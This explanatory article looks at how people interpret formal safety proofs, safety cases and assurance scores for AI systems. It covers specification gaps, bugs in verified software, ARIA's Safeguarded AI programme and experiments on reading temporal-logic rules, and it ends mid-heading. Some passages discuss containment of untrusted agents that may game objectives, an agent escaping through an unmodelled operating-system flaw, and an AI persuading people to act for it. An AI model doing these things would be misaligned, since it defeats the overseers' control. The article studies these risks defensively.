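# How people read and trust formal safety proofs and assurance scores for AI systems

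## What does an overseer receive when an AI system comes with a safety proof or score?

Most developers support the claim that an AI system is safe by running it on many inputs and looking for failures. Some use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long done this for hardware and ordinary software, and more recently for neural networks. Others write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They may add an assurance score, a number or grade that sums up how well a safety claim is supported.

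An overseer is a person who must accept, question or reject an AI system based on its safety proof or score. Often the overseer sees only a line of program output, a percentage or a badge, and has to work out how much of the system's behaviour it covers.

Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, glosses verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" In formal verification, the requirement to be proved is a specification written in a formal language. A proof can show that the system meets this specification, but it cannot settle validation, which means judging whether the specification captures what people want.

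### One verified claim, from formula to verdict

A robo-adviser is a program that invests clients' money without a human adviser. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, use one as their example in a study of what clients make of such proofs. With brackets added, their specification reads:

∀x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

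Here x is everything a client enters, and f(x) is the portfolio the program recommends. ∀x means "whatever the client enters", the arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The first half is the safety claim that every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio.

A toy adviser makes the steps visible. Suppose it asks for two numbers, the client's tolerance for losses, t, from 0 to 10, and the years the money can stay invested, h, from 0 to 40. It then sets the percentage of shares in the portfolio:

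s = 5 + 6 · max(0, t − 2) + 0.2 · h

Many neural networks use the same operations, weighted sums and max(0, ·) steps, but far more of them. Let "risk-averse" mean t ≤ 3 and "low-risk" mean s ≤ 20. Raising t or h never lowers s, so among risk-averse clients the share s is largest at t = 3 and h = 40, where it equals 5 + 6 + 8 = 19. This is below 20, so the claim holds for every risk-averse client, including those with combinations of answers that no tester would have tried.

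Nobody can spot the worst case of a real network by eye, so a program called a solver receives the network and the requirement as one logical formula and searches for a violation. Here, a violation is a client who counts as risk-averse but gets a portfolio that is not low-risk. If the solver establishes that no such client exists, it typically returns "unsat", short for "unsatisfiable". This is the good result, although it looks like a failure message to a newcomer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains that Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust, accepts a function when its solver returns "unsat" for every query. If a violation does exist, the solver returns it as a counterexample. For instance, if the toy adviser's developers had counted t = 4 as risk-averse, the solver could have returned a client with t = 4 and h = 40, whose portfolio holds 25% shares. A solver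 may also run out of time, in which case the overseer doesn't learn whether a violation exists.

A favourable verdict leaves quite a lot open. The formula has no term for profit, so a portfolio with 19% shares can pass and still lose money. It has no term for honesty either, so a program that hid its fees would pass. RiskAverse(x) tests only the client's answers, so a nervous client who misreads the question and enters 7 counts as tolerant of risk. The verdict also depends on the proof's assumptions, which are everything it takes as given, including the model of the environment and the match between that model and the real system. The toy proof assumes that h is never above 40. If the web form lets someone enter 60, a client with t = 3 gets 23% shares, even though the proof is still valid.

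A formula and its English paraphrase can differ. Tausch and colleagues describe an adviser that recommends riskier portfolios only to clients who say they are comfortable with risk. But their formula permits a high-risk portfolio for a client who is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking, because neither half of the formula applies to that client. They also write that a system proved correct in this way "can be employed in real world safely", which is fair for the one property under its assumptions but too strong for the adviser as a whole.

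### Why an untrusted AI can search for the proof

Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. In the toy case, someone had to notice that the worst client is at t = 3 and h = 40, but checking the claim takes one addition. For a real network, the search may involve dividing the space of possible answers into many regions and computing an upper limit on s in each. A checker only has to confirm that the regions cover the whole space and that each limit follows. It does this using a certificate, which is a machine-checkable object, such as a proof, showing that a system meets a specification. The word can mislead outsiders, because a "certified" product is usually one that an agency has inspected and approved. Tausch and colleagues use "certification" in that everyday sense and contrast it with formal verification.

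De Bruijn's criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, is the idea that a small program should be able to recheck any proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains it as storing the low-level logical proof in full so that an independent program can check it later. He quotes a definition by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, in which the proof may run to several megabytes but the verifying program can be small, because it only has to check whether the proof follows a small number of logical rules. Anyone who doubts the result can run their own checker. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk described humans supplying the definitions and proofs and the machine doing the checking. AI systems can now supply the proofs too, and the argument for trusting the result stays the same because it doesn't depend on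 who found the proof.

Proof search used to be extremely slow. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. The agency argues that such work can be handed to machines because "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

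The checker could contain a bug. Users of Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, can guard against this by running several checkers. Lean (2026) lists a reference version in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself, and a disagreement between them exposes bugs that no single checker would reveal. A checker may also reject a correct certificate. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, this reduces the number of correct certificates accepted but never causes an incorrect one to be accepted, so a rejection is not evidence that the system is unsafe.

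An overseer should know about Lean's "sorry", a placeholder that an author can write in place of a missing proof. The checker's core accepts it because Lean treats it as an axiom, a statement that needs no proof. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, therefore adds an audit that lists every axiom a proof uses and rejects any beyond three standard ones. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware project that uses the same audit and in which no human reviews any proof. Review there covers only whether the proof passed the checker and whether the statement is the intended one.

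The trusted part is still larger than the phrase "small checker" suggests. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and the method assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective. The trusted part includes the core of a proof assistant, compilers, the programs that read the input files and print the verdicts, and human review of the specifications.

### Four outputs that look alike

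A proof result is only one of the things that may reach an overseer's desk. For the financial adviser, four different outputs might read like this:

| Output | What the overseer reads | What stands behind it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof result | "Verified: every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio" | A checker confirmed each step of a proof | Everything outside the specification, and whether the assumptions hold |
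| Proved bound on a probability | "The chance that a low-risk portfolio loses a tenth of its value in a year is below 1 in 10,000" | A checker confirmed a proof about a mathematical model of the market | Whether the market behaves like the model |
| Judged confidence in a safety case | "Assessors are 95% confident that the adviser is fit for retail clients" | People weighed an argument and its evidence | Whether other assessors would give the same figure |
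| The model's own stated confidence | "I am 87% sure that this portfolio suits you" | The AI system produced the number | How often such statements turn out right |

The proved bound is the easiest of these to over-read, since it has the form of a measured accident rate. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example that in simplified notation comes to:

P(for some person v: Harmed(v) if the AI acts ∧ not Harmed(v) if the AI does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

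The probability is taken over the possible courses of events in a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A specification needs a world model to cover physical harm, because the system's inputs and outputs alone do not include people getting hurt. The formula counts only people who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, so the bound does not cover accidents that the AI fails to prevent. Because the formula refers to "some person", it also treats harm to one person and harm to a thousand as the same event.

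A model's own confidence score has no such derivation. Koomullil writes that an "87% confidence" score reflects the data a system learned from and not truth. That is a little sweeping, because one can test such scores. If the system is right in about 87 of every 100 cases where it gives that score, the score is informative. This match between stated confidence and accuracy is called calibration.

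An overseer can also receive a proof and a score combined. In Koomullil's design for patent analysis, a language-processing model scores how well each feature of a product matches a patent claim, and formally verified code combines the scores into one percentage. The proof covers only the combining step. Koomullil compares the verified code to a formally verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but leaves the accuracy of the input figures to the user. Someone who sees "verified" next to the final percentage could easily think it means the model's match scores were verified.

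### Who the overseers are, and what it means for them to trust

A formal methods specialist can read the specification, list the assumptions and rerun the checker, but may not know whether a 20% limit on shares is sensible for a cautious pensioner. A domain engineer, here an expert on investment risk, can judge the limit but may not be able to read the formula.

An executive or regulator usually decides from a summary, often for a system that another organisation built and verified. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI* that anyone who did not produce the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question "and not some other system". The end user, here the client, may get one sentence or a seal. Tausch and colleagues observe that a mathematical proof is as opaque to non-experts as the AI system it is about.

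Research on how these people respond uses a few terms with fixed meanings. Trust is the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal under uncertainty. Tausch and colleagues take this definition from the human factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, whose 2004 version adds that the person must be vulnerable, with something to lose. Reliance is acting on a system's output. People may rely on a system they trust little, as when a client reports little trust in an automated adviser but still hands over her savings because a human adviser costs more. Over-trust is trusting a system more than its actual reliability warrants, which can lead to misuse. Under-trust is trusting it less than its reliability warrants, which can lead people to leave a useful system idle. Researchers describe trust, too, as calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Automation bias is the tendency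 to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself.

A proof makes trust hard to calibrate because it justifies more trust on some questions than on others. A client who takes "verified" to mean that her money is safe from losses over-trusts the toy adviser. An auditor who recomputes by hand whether each client with t ≤ 3 and h ≤ 40 received at most 20% shares under-trusts it. A single rating of "how much do you trust this system?" would not show which error a person is making.

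### Where the question comes from

Much of the current interest goes back to 2024, when David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proposal was a response to the limits of testing. Dalrymple argues in his thesis for Safeguarded AI, the ARIA research programme he directed, that a finite set of test questions can reveal a safety problem, but finding no problem gives very little confidence that none exists.

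The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. People would audit every change to the models and specifications. Dalrymple named electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible first uses. He hoped that success would make it rational for rival developers and states to agree to use superhuman AI only under such safeguards.

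Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said general AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. It then moved the applications strand from physical systems to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple became technical adviser and Nora Ammann succeeded him as programme director. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

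The £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027 and has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The May 2026 call sets out eight-week cycles in which a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent group attacks it for one, and the last week goes to review. ARIA wants the software attacked even after it has a proof because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real route of attack, and assumptions may fail once the software is in use.

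Software is the easier case for an overseer because its specification need not include a model of a power grid or a patient, but people still have to read the specification. Ammann writes that as proof search and verification scale up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs ...", which people must understand and audit carefully. One strand of the programme therefore funds ways to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the toy adviser, such a tool would have to show the client who types 60 into the form to someone who knows that this client exists.

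## What can still be wrong when the proof is valid?

A valid proof can still rest on a poor specification or a false assumption. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, wants AI agents to attach a certificate to their actions, but warns that a certificate cannot show that its specification is the right one.

Most evidence on where faults occur comes from ordinary verified software, such as servers and compilers, where people have had years to look for them. Verified AI systems are newer, and most reports on their weaknesses were written by their own developers.

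### Faults in the specification

IronFleet is a verified program that runs on several servers at once and keeps their copies of some data in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet's code discards duplicate requests. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found that IronFleet's specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If the requests had been bank transfers, the altered program could have made a customer pay twice even though its proof was valid.

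IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission. They had set out to prove linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like a single machine, and they did not understand the term to cover duplicates. They added a comment to the code to warn readers. So specialists disagreed about what the proved property covered, even though they agreed on its name.

Some specifications hold no matter what the system does. Suppose the toy adviser's developers had defined "risk-averse" as a tolerance below 0, on a scale that starts at 0. The claim that every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio would then be vacuously true, because no client is risk-averse, and a solver would confirm it at once. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar fault in Chapar, a verified data store. One check should have confirmed that anyone who sees a post announcing a photo can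 also see the photo. But it ran only when the post was there, and it tested for the post instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, report a case that is harder to spot. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework through which an AI agent reads files and uses tools, and had language models write the formal policy from a template. One agent program's sensitive actions did not match the template's fields, and a model that could read the program's source code left a field empty. A rule about every entry in that field then held automatically because the field had no entries, and nothing monitored the agent's real actions. The verifier accepted the policy, as did three automatic checks that the researchers had built to reject bad specifications, including one designed to catch vacuous specifications.

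Someone also has to translate ordinary language into a formula. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) did this for 500 real programming tasks, most of them bug reports. In one report, a chart's axis doesn't stretch to fit the whole histogram. In the formal version, a box must contain every point of the plot, and each of the box's four sides must touch a point. A translator could easily forget the second condition. A box a thousand times too wide would then satisfy the formula, even though the histogram would be too small to read.

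Ma and colleagues also asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications, giving it each task's description and the existing code but not the correct repair. Only 56% of these specifications passed an audit. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. An overseer can easily miss such an omission, because every line of the specification can be correct. The auditors were language models, so both percentages are estimates.

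### Faults between the proof and the running system

Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues built a test in which a duplicate of an old update arrived late and overwrote a newer value. A user then saw the reply to a request but not the request. The proof was still valid, but only for a network that doesn't duplicate messages.

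Even arithmetic can differ between the proof's model and the machine. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a search routine in Java's standard library whose bug went unnoticed for nine years. The routine finds the middle of a range as (low + high) / 2. A textbook proof that this works assumes that whole numbers can grow without limit. In Java, the sum wraps round to a negative number once it passes 2,147,483,647, which can happen in a list of more than about a billion items.

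The verified code may also differ from the code that runs. Verdi's developers wrote their code for this other verified server program and proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq, which then translated it into the programming language OCaml. One translated function called itself once for every entry that a lagging server had missed. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory reserved for them and crashed the lead server. The proof covered the function's answer but not the memory needed to compute it.

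Sometimes the proof covers only a design, and the code written from it can still have bugs. Raft, a method for keeping servers in agreement, has a formal specification, and many companies have written their own programs that follow it. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, traces bugs in such programs to assumptions programmers made when turning the specification into code. It still expects that programs written without any formal specification would have had far more bugs.

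The checking tools can fail too. Fonseca and colleagues found two bugs that let IronFleet's verification framework accept incorrect programs. One occurred when software libraries were incompatible, and the other when the operating system sent a signal to the running process. Both were in the tools that pass files to the verifier and report its results. Lean users can recheck a proof with a second program, which protects against a faulty checker but doesn't help someone who reads only the message printed by a faulty script.

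### What bug hunts in verified software found

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, about 108,000 lines of code between them, by reading the code and by testing it with lost messages, failed disk operations and similar trouble. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroyed saved data |
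| Specification | 2 | Duplicate requests allowed |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incorrect programs accepted |
| The protocols for keeping servers in agreement | 0 | None |

The researchers found no protocol bugs in over eight months of searching, which is the best evidence here in favour of verification. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and mature unverified systems have many bugs. The researchers also found no bugs in the linking code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts. The linking code, specifications and tool scripts typically came to only a few hundred lines, so the parts most worth inspecting were small. However, the study covers only three research prototypes, and the researchers looked mainly at source code, so they may have missed faults elsewhere.

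Safety engineers on a mailing list disagreed about how to interpret these results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, stressed the absence of protocol bugs. Jones (2017), in a reply of the same title, objected that the proper comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is fair, because Fonseca and colleagues compared the three systems' bugs with known bugs in unverified systems and did not examine what the same effort spent on testing would have achieved.

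*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) comes closer to a fair comparison because it tested verified and unverified compilers in the same way. Compilers translate source code into machine instructions. The researchers generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

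One of these compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. The proof did not cover the front end, which reads the source code, and Yang and colleagues found mistranslations there. They also found that the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could emit instructions the processor couldn't represent. But CompCert had no mistranslation bugs in the parts of the compiler where all the others had them. By early 2011, about six processor-years of testing had found no mistranslations in its development version. These results don't answer Jones's question about cost, since CompCert took years of expert work, but AI-written proofs may change how much work is needed.

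### How recent systems list what they trust

Moon and Varshney make no assumption about whether the AI is well behaved. Their proof treats it as a source of arbitrary actions and shows that the framework around it permits only those that the policy allows. In PocketFlow, this means that the agent can read files only in its own workspace, can use only approved tools and must stop after a set number of steps. They then list everything that an overseer still has to trust:

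- the policy itself
- the mapping between the formal model and the program
- the small piece of code that passes the AI's actions to the framework
- Dafny, the tool that checks the proof and compiles the verified code
- the assumption that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world

Moon and Varshney also name three ways for a safety failure to arise. A step of the proof may fail, the agent may reach the outside world by an unmodelled route, or the policy may not capture what people intended. Only a failed proof produces an error message. If an agent escaped through a flaw in the operating system, the overseer's screen would still show "verified". Moon and Varshney cite one such flaw in the Linux kernel that went undetected for nearly ten years. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage when something gets past the framework.

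The paper's subtitle, "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", is accurate for the three rules in the policy, but the method cannot express lying or manipulation, as the paper acknowledges. The guarantee also depends on how little the framework lets the agent do. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions gives almost no assurance.

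In SWE-Proof, if a repair meets the formal specification, the matching change to the real Python program should fix the reported bug. Ma and colleagues say that this link is not a proof. It depends on their formal summaries of existing functions being true, and on the verified repair, often written in another language, doing the same thing as the Python change. They could only test these two points. For the second, they compared their reference repairs with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs per task. Where the verified repair was in a language they could not run, an AI agent first translated it back into Python, a step they call the weakest link in the guarantee. They add that no formal guarantee can connect a specification to what the person who reported the bug had in mind.

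In an example from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), two AI agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and neither knows the other's plan. Both proposals go to a central program, with a proof that no change it accepts can break the spending rule. The system will enforce that rule even if it is badly written. Real software can also have bugs the proof doesn't cover, so Sterling advises builders to add a monitor that watches for exactly the behaviour the proof rules out. The monitor is there to catch those bugs, though an overseer might take it as a sign that the developers doubt their proof.

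### What a reader must still inspect in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Pure mathematics has no network or disk to model, so fewer gaps remain. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog about formalised mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 without it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

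A reader therefore has to find out first whether a given manuscript has Lean code. Fortnow's guide puts a "Lean" badge on families of related papers, so the badge doesn't show that every paper in a family has a checked proof. Anyone who remembered OpenAI's previous release could easily have assumed that every paper had one, because The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that all ten of those results came with a Lean certificate.

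The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It is unclear whether any of the three had Lean code, so the withdrawals aren't evidence for or against machine checking. A proof checker would normally catch a wrong sign inside a proof. If the manuscripts did have complete Lean proofs, those proofs must have used a different argument or proved a different statement.

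OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Retraction Watch reports that the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Even where Lean code exists, a reader has to check that the Lean theorem still matches the corrected statement.

For a manuscript with code, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that Lean's core does not cover. The file may assume extra axioms, which an audit like Koomullil's would list. It may contain shortcuts, such as "sorry" or native_decide, a command that hands part of the checking to a compiler and so adds to the code one has to trust. Finally, the Lean statement may not be the conjecture named in the manuscript's title, and a person has to judge that by reading.

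Stating a conjecture correctly in a formal language is hard because familiar symbols can have unfamiliar meanings. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 5 = 0. If someone writes the gap between two natural numbers as a − b, the gap is 0 in Lean whenever b is larger. Lean could accept a valid proof of the resulting statement, and the original conjecture would still be open.

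### How a small chance of a flaw swamps a tiny stated risk

Ord and colleagues show how to take such flaws into account. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the overall risk is

P(X) = P(A) · P(X | A) + P(not A) · P(X | not A)

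In words, this is the chance that the argument is sound times the stated risk, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk in that case. Let the chance of a flaw be one in 1,000 and the risk if flawed be 1%:

P(X) = 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total, but a better proof that lowered the stated risk to one in a trillion would barely change it.

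The total risk depends heavily on the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is, and nobody knows either number well. Ord and colleagues use a risk of one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, rather than the 1% in the example above, and get a total of just over one in a million. A flawed argument also doesn't always mean the system is dangerous. IronFleet's specification didn't cover duplicate requests, but its code handled them correctly.

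Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers to gauge the chance of a flaw. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000. One estimate is that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Formal proofs differ from journal papers, so these figures are at most a rough guide.

The same paper splits the argument into a theory, a model derived from it and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three hold up:

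P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate, given the theory) · P(calculations correct)

A proof checker mainly improves the last factor, the calculations. This helps because Ord and colleagues think an error rate of one in 1,000 per simple calculation is not unreasonable. But with made-up values of 99.9% for the theory and 99% each for the model and the calculations, the chance of a flaw is about 2.1%. Perfect calculations would reduce it to 1.1%, and further checking would not lower it any more. A specification that omits a real danger counts as an inadequate model in this scheme.

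Ord and colleagues point out that when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so extra uncertainty suggests that the true risk is higher than stated. For moderate risks, they agree that it could just as well be lower. They also reject the idea that the problem is hopeless because every argument might be flawed, since a second, independent argument makes it less likely that everything has failed at once. Independence is the hard part for an overseer to achieve, because two proofs of the same specification share its omissions. A verified framework and a separately built sandbox are much less likely to fail for the same reason.

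### How far can formal guarantees reach?

Andrew Dickson argues in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it. He says the AI threats that worry people most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail for a proof about them to mean much. On this view, success in verifying compilers is little evidence that AI safety can be proved, because a compiler's job has an exact mathematical description, unlike "do no harm".

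Dalrymple's proposal for guaranteed safe AI already makes every proof relative to a world model. Its defenders can add that a model need not be detailed to be useful, as long as it errs on the safe side. SWE-Proof works this way on a small scale. Its summary of an existing function may state a weaker guarantee than the function meets, and the proof still holds if the weaker guarantee is enough. An engineer can likewise prove that a bridge stands under any load up to 40 tonnes without predicting the traffic. The difficulty is knowing whether the model covers a wide enough range of conditions. Engineers can set a weight limit for a bridge and weigh lorries, but it's not obvious what one would measure for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

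In response, Moon and Varshney leave society out of the model and verify only the software gate through which the agent acts. Their strongest argument is that this guarantee does not weaken as the AI becomes more capable, because the proof already covers every action the AI could send through the gate. Safety training and monitoring offer no comparable guarantee. But the proof does not rule out that a capable AI could persuade a person to do the harmful thing for it while using only permitted actions.

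In SWE-Proof, Opus 4.8's repairs passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. That figure fell to 58.2% when AI auditors searched for inputs on which the repairs went wrong, so the tests had missed many faulty repairs. Given a correct formal specification, the model passed the tests on 95.1% of tasks, averaged over three verification tools, and nearly all of those repairs also passed verification. Some of the gain came because the specification showed which code to change. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none.

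Formal guarantees therefore look well supported where someone can write down the right requirement and control the ways it could be bypassed. Both are realistic for a file system or a payment limit. The sceptics' doubts are about physical and social harm. ARIA's programme will now do less to test those doubts because it has moved from physical systems to cybersecurity.

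## Can people check a specification or a proof by reading it?

Even when a machine has checked a proof, people still have to judge whether the specification is right. When no machine has checked it, as with the roughly 400 OpenAI manuscripts that came without Lean code, they have to judge the proof too. Researchers have tested both skills. The evidence on specifications is direct because participants read real formal notation, but the systems it described were small games, panels of lights and textbook programs.

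Engineers often assume that people can read specifications. Some specifications are written in temporal logic, a family of languages for rules about behaviour over time. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications understandable to humans. Only three cited any social science in support, and none reported testing the specifications on people other than their own authors. One formula from this literature sets one further condition if a value z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, and a different one if it doesn't.

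### Reading one temporal rule

Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time limits to statements about measurable quantities. G₀₋₂₀(p), where G stands for "globally", means p holds at every step from 0 to 20. F₀₋₃₀(p), where F stands for "finally", means p holds at at least one step from 0 to 30.

Suppose a robot wins a game if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of a red player. The red players stand still. Let d be the robot's distance from the nearest one. Someone proposes this rule for the robot:

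G₀₋₂₀(d > 1) ∧ F₀₋₃₀(at goal)

The first half of the rule requires the robot to stay away from red players for the first 20 steps, and the second half requires it to reach the goal by step 30. A robot can obey the rule and win, for example by walking straight to the goal and arriving at step 15. But the rule doesn't guarantee a win, because the first half no longer applies after step 20. A robot that brushes past a red player at step 25 and reaches the goal at step 28 loses without breaking the rule. Changing the 20 to 30 would fix this.

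A reader can understand every symbol in the rule and still get the answer wrong. She reads "stays clear of red, reaches the goal", pictures the direct route, sees that it wins and approves the rule without checking whether it also permits a loss, which was the question.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked 62 adults this kind of question. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also emailed formal methods groups to recruit experts. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant saw 30 pairs, each made up of a map and a rule for the blue team in a game of capture the flag. To win, blue had to bring a flag home without running into red. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that follows the rule wins, no plan can follow the rule, or some plan that follows the rule loses. They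 earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performer earned a further $25.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time without looking at the map would give about 50%, because half of the rules in the pool were valid. The 45% is a poor result, but it understates how often participants noticed that something was wrong, because they got no credit if they saw that a rule was faulty but chose the wrong kind of fault.

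The researchers showed the rules in three formats: the raw formula, near-English text with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented, and a decision tree, which AI researchers often describe as easy for humans to interpret. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested rules didn't produce significantly more errors either, but all the rules were short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that none was longer than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

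Participants were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to declare a rule valid whether or not it is. They suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is a bad bias for a safety reviewer to have, and critics of safety cases worry about a similar tendency to agree.

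Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity was associated with higher scores, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is perfect), and these experts' scores varied widely. The experts were very confident, and not significantly more so when they were right than when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when right. A manager who asks an expert "how sure are you that this rule is safe?" may therefore learn very little from the answer. However, with only 13 experts, the study could have missed a modest difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

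### Making people work through examples

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, tried to improve on this result at the same laboratory. They used active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They used the game described above, with a goal to reach in 30 steps. Each participant judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would get 50% right on average.

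The researchers divided participants into three groups. A control group only gave answers. A second group had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the rule. Participants in this group who failed three times in a row could give up and guess, and the researchers counted those guesses as wrong.

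| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group did better than guessing, but accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. After the researchers excluded eight people who rushed or gave up, each group had only about 15. A rough calculation from the table puts the effect of drawing paths with feedback between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16, so it could still improve accuracy by a useful amount, though not dramatically.

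The increase from 45% to 65% isn't clear evidence of progress, because participants chose from three answers in the first experiment and only two in the second. The second average also excludes people who gave up, which probably raised it.

The paths participants drew help explain why the exercise did so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were meant to illustrate, so many participants had not understood what the rule allowed. When a rule was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that obeyed it. Under the faulty rule above, the instructions let a participant draw three direct routes to the goal, see the program accept all three and still answer "valid". A tool that searched for a losing path and displayed it would instead give people a counterexample, which belongs with the other ways of presenting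 a proof.

Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the affirmation bias is less well established than the low scores. However, when Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of a related logic, they again found that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. Confidence was again uninformative, since it was not significantly higher for right answers than for wrong ones in any group.

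### Errors by trained readers

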